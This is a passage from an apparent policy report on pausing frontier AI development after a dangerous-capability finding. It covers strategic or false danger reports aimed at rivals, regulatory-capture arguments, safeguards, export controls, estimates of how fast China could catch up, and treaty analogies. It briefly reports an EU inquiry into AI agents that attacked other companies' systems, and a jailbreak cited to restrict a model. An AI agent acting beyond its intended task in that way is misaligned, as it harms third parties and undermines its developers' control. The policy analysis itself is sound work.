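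An honest developer with the same figures would also make a net gain of $200 million. This incentive is useful because the developer would report a real danger without any threat of a fine. A legislature should therefore try to make false reports unprofitable while preserving the gain from true ones.

A true report can also be strategic, even if it meets every deadline. Suppose A suspects in March that its new model could help design a pathogen, and B plans to release a competing model in June. A waits until the last week of May to run the biology test, gets a positive result and notifies the regulator within 72 hours. The resulting pause stops B's release. A's report is true, so no penalty for false reports applies. If A used the two months to finish its own training run, its loss from the pause might fall from $300 million to $100 million, and the report would be worth $400 million. The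 public is still better off with this pause than without it, because the danger is real, but nobody addressed it from March to May.

Developers can time their reports to block rivals more easily if minor flaws count as findings. In June 2026 the US government cited a jailbreak when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity and argued that the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, every developer would have a true finding to report under that standard whenever a rival was about to release a model.

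### Raising rivals' costs

Economists have studied this kind of strategy since Steven Salop and David Scheffman published *Raising Rivals' Costs* in 1983. In the older theory of predatory behaviour, a company sells below cost until its rivals go bankrupt, then raises its prices. This is risky because the company loses money at first and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a company can profit sooner by raising its rivals' costs, even if the rivals stay in the market.

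The strategy can be profitable even if it raises the company's own costs. Suppose a new rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit A makes and $3 to each unit B makes, and the market price rises by $2. A then earns $1 more on every unit it sells. A pause is an extreme case, since B can't release a new model at any cost for 60 days. A's $300 million loss corresponds to its $1 cost increase in this example, and A accepts the loss for the larger gain.

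### Drug makers' petitions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long received safety warnings from companies that stand to profit from them. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the agency to act. The maker of a brand-name drug can use one to argue that a cheaper generic copy needs more testing before approval. The FDA often answered such petitions before approving the generic, so even a petition with no chance of success could delay the approval.

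Most of these petitions fail. *Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study*, by Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander (2012), found that the FDA denied 81% of brand-name companies' petitions between 2001 and 2010. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied*, by Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016), found that the FDA denied 92% of petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could affect pending generic drugs. Companies had filed nearly 40% of those petitions within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring, and the FDA denied almost all of these late petitions. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, by Robin Feldman and colleagues (2017), found that petitions with the potential to delay a generic drug had doubled as a share of all FDA citizen petitions since 2003, from about 10% to 20%.

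A high rate of denial doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may sincerely raise a concern that turns out to be wrong. The late filing is more suspicious, because a company worried about a generic drug's safety would have little reason to wait until its own monopoly was about to end.

The evidence on actual delay is more mixed. In its complaint about the antibiotic Vancocin, the Federal Trade Commission counted 43 FDA filings and three lawsuits by the drug's maker, ViroPharma, in a campaign that began in 2006. The FDA rejected the company's petition in April 2012 and approved generic versions the same day. But the FDA has reported to Congress that petitions have delayed only a small number of approvals since a 2007 reform. The studies of timing show when companies file, but not when the FDA would have approved each generic drug without the petitions.

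Petitions are tempting because they cost little compared with the sales they can protect. Suppose a drug has sales of $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. If a petition costs $500,000 and has a 1% chance of delaying a generic by 150 days, it protects about $4.1 million in expected sales. The company keeps selling its drug in the meantime, so L is close to zero. A developer that triggers an industry-wide pause has to stop its own work too, so it would probably abuse the procedure less often. But an automatic standstill would stop its rivals within a day or two, whereas the FDA can approve a generic while a petition is pending.

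The 2007 reform barred the FDA from delaying an approval because of a petition unless public health required it. The agency now has 150 days to answer. It may also reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face, but the agency has told Congress that this test is very hard to meet. Another provision would be more useful for AI. It requires petitioners to certify when they first learned of the information they rely on. If A had to certify when it first suspected the danger, it would have to admit the delay from March to May or lie, and internal messages could expose the lie.

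### The charge of regulatory capture

The same suspicion about regulation in general has come up in the American debate about pacing AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks thought the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to build less, so his advice works only if each company stops separately.

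Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which big companies can absorb but which make no sense for the many small custom models businesses use.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of those models, because it covers only large developers of very large models. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked regulators to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The argument about fixed costs is stronger for a challenger just large enough to be covered. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. *Democratic Governance of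 Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) similarly compares the audits and evaluations that OpenAI's proposals would require to a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that AI legislation should not weaken existing liability law, and that complying with the legislation should not by itself exempt a company from liability. That answers one of Sacks's complaints from September. They still disagree about whether liability is enough, and Amodei has the better case on the worst dangers, since a lawsuit can't undo a pandemic and no company could pay the damages.

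Safety advocates object to the charge for a different reason. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. When the finding is biological, this concern supports testing models of any size. But that would put more of the cost on small companies, so a legislature can't fully satisfy both these advocates and Sacks.

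Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Anthropic but does not share Sacks's trust in the market. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that commercial ambition comes first, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Karpf describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", partly because it would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, since a rule costs little to a company that already follows it. But a careful company would also want others to adopt its precautions, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad.

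Karpf proposes government supervision backed by serious penalties. This is an argument against letting a leading company set the pace and for giving a regulator the power to confirm findings and choose the terms of a pause. It also raises a concern about the standstill, because the reporting developer decides when it begins.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. He gave examples in October in an answer to Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, including the company's support for SB 53, its strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put profit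 first, but much weaker evidence about whether the rules it proposes would favour it.

Calvin and Mowshowitz want stricter rules than Anthropic does. Calvin criticized the company for retreating from unilateral commitments to pause and for drafting a bill that he thought would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz considers even the safety practices that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

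These critics suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, while Sacks suspects the opposite. Both could be partly right if a rule were expensive for challengers to follow and easy for Anthropic. But a company that planned to freeze its rivals with threshold reports would want the government to be able to block models easily, and Anthropic's draft would have made blocking them difficult. The draft is therefore some evidence against that motive, though we would also expect such a draft from a company protecting its own models.

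### Safeguards

A regulator can't read a developer's motives, so it has to make false and badly timed reports less profitable. The table gives a rough judgement of how well six safeguards would do this, and whether they would discourage honest developers from reporting.

| Safeguard | Effect on false reports | Effect on true reports timed to hurt rivals | Discourages honest reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
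| Independent replication | Strong | None | Very little |
| Stricter terms for the reporting developer | Strong | Strong | Yes, a great deal |
| Fine for proven bad faith | Moderate | Weak | Little |
| Fine for every unconfirmed finding | Strong | None | Yes, a great deal |
| Bar on using the pause to improve models | Moderate | Moderate | Somewhat |
| Fixed dates for tests | Weak | Strong | Very little |

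Replication shortens the time in which a false report can do harm. If gains and losses build up evenly over a 60-day pause, and outside testers disprove A's finding after 21 days, A gains $175 million from its rivals' delay and loses $105 million itself. To deter a false report, the expected sanction then has to exceed $70 million instead of $200 million. The testers should prepare the model themselves. Otherwise A could train a copy heavily on virus data, report the alarming result and appear to have been thorough. The testers would have to judge whether a malicious user could realistically do the same.

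Alaga and Schuett also recommend making evaluations transparent, so that other researchers can check that a test serves a safety purpose. They recommend protecting whistleblowers too, reasoning that faking a finding would take several teams, and that managers would be less likely to trust everyone involved if anyone could report the scheme. Whistleblower protection helps less against strategically timed tests, because one manager can postpone a test without telling anyone why.

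Keeping the reporting developer paused for longer than its rivals would deter strategic reports, but it is a poor idea because it would bring back the disadvantage of pausing alone. At $5 million a day, another 40 days would eliminate A's $200 million profit. An honest developer would lose the same amount, and probably more, because its rivals could overtake it during those 40 days.

Penalties need a narrow definition of bad faith for the same reason. Suppose the regulator fined A $800 million whenever a second test failed to confirm its finding. If a third of first results were false alarms, an honest developer would expect to pay about $267 million for reporting, more than the $200 million it stood to gain. Fining only knowingly false statements would avoid punishing honest mistakes, but such a fine is harder to impose. US courts shield companies from antitrust claims over petitions to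 the government, even those meant to hurt a competitor, unless no reasonable person could expect the petition to succeed. Courts might be equally reluctant to punish a report with some scientific basis.

Punishment can also come too late. The Federal Trade Commission sued over the Vancocin petitions in 2017, five years after the campaign had ended. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the provision the agency had used covered only current or imminent violations. A pause law would have to cover past reports explicitly.

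A ban on using the pause to improve one's own models would reduce the gain from a false report. If $200 million of A's $500 million gain came from research it could do while its rivals' large training runs were paused, the ban would leave A with $300 million, the same amount it loses by pausing. A would no longer profit from a false report, even without a fine. An honest developer would also lose the $200 million but would still be no worse off for reporting. The ban should apply to every developer in the pause, since a laggard could otherwise use the time to catch up. It also requires reliable records of computing work, and it can't remove what A gains from B's new model reaching customers two months late.

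Fixed test dates deal with the gap that the other safeguards leave. If the law required a biology test each time a model's training reached a set amount of computation, A would have had to test in March, whatever B was planning for June. The regulator would still have to keep the tests up to date. Khan warns that a body that revises its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. The leader could press for a test that its own model was likely to pass and a rival's was likely to fail. Public notice and comment before each change would give rivals a chance to object, although the regulator would have to keep the test questions secret.

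## How far a national pause reaches across borders

The procedures described so far assume that the regulator can enforce a pause on every rival that matters. A US order would constrain a laboratory in Beijing much less than one in San Francisco, and an EU order would have little effect on training outside Europe. A foreign developer that is close enough behind may reach the dangerous capability while everyone else waits.

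### Whom Washington and Brussels can bind

| Developer | Washington's lever | Brussels' lever | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company | An order to the company | An order to the company | It may move work abroad |
| Its foreign subsidiaries and data centres | An order to the parent company | An order to the parent company | The host country may forbid them to obey |
| Foreign company selling into the market | A ban on sales | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | It can keep training at home |
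| Foreign company with no presence | Chip export controls | Very little, since member states issue export licences | The chips it already has keep working |

Congress would have to state explicitly that a pause applies abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a US statute has no effect outside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A well-drafted law could order a US company to stop work at its foreign subsidiaries, such as Google DeepMind in London. A 2012 sanctions law set a precedent by letting the US government fine a company for its foreign subsidiaries' dealings with Iran.

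The host country can resist a pause order. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions. Britain would have little reason to shelter a model that could help design a pathogen, but it might object to a pause if it had heard nothing about the finding. A US regulator would therefore do well to brief governments that host US developers' labs before issuing an order.

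Model weights are easier to move abroad than the people who developed the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an export rule of 19 November removed a control, which the government had stopped enforcing in 2025, on sending certain model weights abroad. A pause order would therefore need its own ban on transferring the weights to anyone the order doesn't cover.

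The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Whether it also covers a model that a company trains and uses only in-house is in dispute. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes questions from the Commission about how the two companies contain and test their models, and notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this testing.

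Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that agents attacking other companies' systems were operating in real-world conditions. The developers could answer that the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the attacks. The virology company has a stronger claim to the exemption than either developer because its model stayed in-house.

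The EU could get around the exemption with a new law that bars a company from the European market unless it pauses worldwide. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. Leaving Europe for a 60-day pause would cost it about $1.6 billion in sales. That is less than the $2 billion the developer in the earlier example lost by being overtaken, so it would leave and keep training. If defying the pause meant a year's exclusion, it would lose $10 billion and would probably stop training.

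### Chip controls

The US government's only real way to influence a developer with no US business is to restrict its supply of chips. It claims authority over advanced chips made with US technology wherever they are. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips, and that China's chips are probably many years behind.

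Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, issued the November rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). A data centre anywhere now needs a licence to obtain advanced US chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of rated processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take roughly ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

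The rule should therefore make it hard to rent enough chips in one place for a large training run. A company could still spread smaller jobs over several data centres, although the rule counts their chips together if the centres are networked to work as one. 760 chips are also more than enough to fine-tune a model on virus papers.

The larger problem for a pause is timing, because chip controls can lengthen the US lead over several years but do very little in the weeks after a finding. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so a 60-day pause would end before they had to comply.

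### How quickly a rival abroad would catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Suppose a pause freezes the frontier for T days, and a developer that starts L days behind covers r days' worth of the frontier's past progress each day. When the pause ends, the gap is

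L − rT

The table assumes that r is 1, so both developers continue at the frontier's normal speed.

| Length of pause | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 93 days behind | 177 days behind |
| 21 days | 72 days behind | 156 days behind |
| 60 days | 33 days behind | 117 days behind |
| 90 days | 3 days behind | 87 days behind |
| 180 days | 87 days ahead | 3 days ahead |

A three-month pause would let the Chinese developer catch up with the paused leaders and would halve Amazon's gap with them. But Amazon is a US company, so the regulator could keep it from gaining ground by including it in the pause. The last row is the least reliable because it assumes that developers would keep the same pace after passing the leaders, when they would have nobody left to learn from.

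Other assumptions could make the gap at the end of a 90-day pause larger. If half of Chinese developers' speed comes from copying new American models, r falls to 0.5 during a pause and Kimi would still be 48 days behind. American companies also have unreleased models. If the best of these is 60 days ahead of their best public model, the real gap is 153 days now and would be 63 after the pause. Chinese companies may be holding back models too, which would shrink the gap. American developers could regain some of the lead afterwards if the pause let them continue small-scale research.

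The choice of test also affects estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives longer estimates of about four months on an index by the research group Epoch AI and 4.4 months on METR's data about the length of tasks that models can complete.

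The longer lag makes little difference. In Mozilla's figures, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but the task length open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. During a three-month pause, open models' task length would grow by a factor of 1.7, which would close almost the whole gap.

A Chinese developer 93 days behind would reach the dangerous capability in about 93 days whether or not American companies paused. In the virology example, US rivals are three weeks behind, so if the company pauses alone, the second dangerous model appears after 21 days. If all US developers pause, it appears after 93, which gives governments another 72 days to prepare, for instance by tightening the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Continuing the pause past day 93 would do less to keep the capability out of the world, and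 the United States would lose its lead. If the Chinese developer then published its model's weights, no regulator could recall them.

### Is the lead long enough?

Alaga and Schuett thought in *Coordinated Pausing* that the worry about China catching up during a pause was overblown. That was reasonable in September 2023, when no Chinese model had matched GPT-4 and US export controls on advanced chips were less than a year old. Chinese models are now much closer to the leading US models, and companies release the best of them for download, so a dangerous one could spread in ways that a model kept on its developer's servers can't. The worry is harder to dismiss today, though it is still a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a short one.

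By contrast, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also sees the US lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. A lead does help with defence, since whoever has the stronger model can find and repair flaws first, but it doesn't protect against a company's own model.

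Amodei takes a middle position. He writes in his September essay that US companies could pace themselves "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead", and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to keep export controls and to seek coordination with China as far as compliance can be verified.

Based on the December figures, that year or two would be hard to gain through a domestic slowdown alone. Suppose US developers slow to 80% of their normal speed and Chinese developers don't slow at all. A 93-day lead then lasts 465 days, in which the US companies make 372 days' worth of progress. Their total delay is 93 days, equal to their original lead, and it would be the same at any other reduced speed. A delay of one or two years would need a lead four to eight times as long, or slower Chinese progress.

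Lifland objects to Amodei's plan on this ground. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that because the US lead is nowhere near that long, an international deal is probably necessary. It wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. (Lifland infers that Amodei considers domestic pacing nearly sufficient. Amodei doesn't say so.)

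They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. If the remaining problems need years, Lifland is right that no national measure can provide that much time. The AI Futures Project's own plan would also use up the lead quickly. After 60 days of talks, 33 days of the lead would be left, and Chinese negotiators would know that.

A trigger for an industry-wide pause requires less time than either plan, because developers have a particular danger to contain. One 60-day pause would use up about two thirds of the US lead over China. Two in a year would use up all of it, unless the US companies regained some ground in between. This makes needless pauses matter more. Under the rule recommended earlier, in which everyone stops during a repeat test, false alarms stop each developer for about 12 days a year, or an eighth of the lead.

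### What the US–China hotline covers

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel about AI, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits.

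The channel is therefore for incidents. Washington originally proposed it for those that could affect national security, according to Sedensky, and Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. Neither government has published a definition of such an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in their public statements about who would staff the channel, what would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert.

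If the virology company reported its finding to the US government, the agreement as published would not require the government to tell China, because the model has harmed nobody. If the US government did tell China, China would not have to stop or test anything. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal also left out chip export controls, so the US was not offering chips in exchange for Chinese restraint.

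The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They did not give the hotline any role in triggering a pause. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination against security risks. The Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

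Sharing testing methods could matter more for a trigger than the dialogue's hotline does. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China is unlikely to act on an American finding unless its own testers can reproduce it. But a test of whether a model can help with pathogens is dangerous to share, just as it is between companies, and each government might suspect the other of using the test to learn how to build the capability.

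### The nuclear notification convention of 1986

Governments have previously agreed to a more precise duty to warn each other. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radioactivity. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

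The convention specifies most of what the hotline leaves unspecified. It applies when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each country names a contact point that is always available. The Soviet Union, China and the United States all joined, so rivals can agree on such a duty, at least after a disaster that nobody could hide.

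But the convention requires only warnings. Neither the country that sends a warning nor the country that receives it has to shut down its reactors, even those that share the design that failed. The Soviet Union restarted two of Chernobyl's three surviving reactors before the end of 1986. The duty to warn also applies only after an accident. An engineer's discovery that a reactor could explode is much closer to a threshold finding, and the convention doesn't require the government to pass it on.

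A similar agreement on AI could define a reportable event as a confirmed result on a named test. Verification would be harder than it was in 1986. Neighbouring countries can detect radioactivity that crosses their borders even if the government responsible keeps silent, but they could not detect a model that stays on a company's servers.

### Treaties that would stop development

Some researchers have drafted agreements that would restrict development as well as require warnings. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴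 operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

The agreement is therefore a moratorium rather than a trigger. Its limits are also very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum.

A trigger would need much of the same inspection. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, that new chips be tracked from the factory, and that inspectors check what the chips are used for. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors already in place could confirm within days that a Chinese or American data centre had stopped a forbidden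 run. If they had to negotiate access after the finding, a 60-day pause would probably end before they got in.

The proposal acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist. It also estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, twice as long as Raschka's December figure suggests. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

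A conditional treaty comes closer to a trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes one that would require strict oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Countries that doubt the danger might find this easier to sign than a standing ban, because they would give up nothing until an audit found unacceptable risk.

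A treaty that required both countries to pause would mean the United States stopping its companies partly on the word of testers who answer to the Chinese government, and China doing the same on the word of American testers. If each country kept a veto, the one that was behind could refuse to pause and use the time to catch up. A more modest treaty might require each government, once the other had confirmed a finding, to test its own developers' models within 21 days and let the other's experts watch. Each country would still decide for itself whether to pause, but it would at least learn whether the other had the same problem, which neither can learn through the current hotline.

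### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Restrictions can also spread across borders without a treaty. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day. Britain and the EU did the same on 12 March, while the US Federal Aviation Administration said it had no basis for grounding the plane. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States followed within hours, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

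Aviation regulators normally rely on a manufacturer's home country to judge its aircraft. In this case they acted before the United States did, because each controls its own airspace and could keep the aircraft out without American permission. The Commission could do much the same with an AI model on sale in Europe. If other countries joined it within days, the US government might find it hard to keep insisting that the model was safe.

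The comparison is weaker for a threshold finding. The crashes were public, whereas a foreign regulator might never hear of a dangerous model that its developer had kept in-house. The groundings also stopped the planes from flying, which is more like taking a product off the market than halting research. And they applied to only one manufacturer's aircraft, so Airbus's competing A320neo kept flying. The episode is good evidence that a restriction on one company's product can spread between countries in three days, but it is not a precedent for stopping that company's competitors.

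The groundings also ended at different times. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months, and European regulators did so in January 2021, after their own review. Chinese airlines didn't fly it again until January 2023. Governments that had paused AI development together might likewise disagree about when it was safe to resume, and the first to lift its pause would put pressure on the others.
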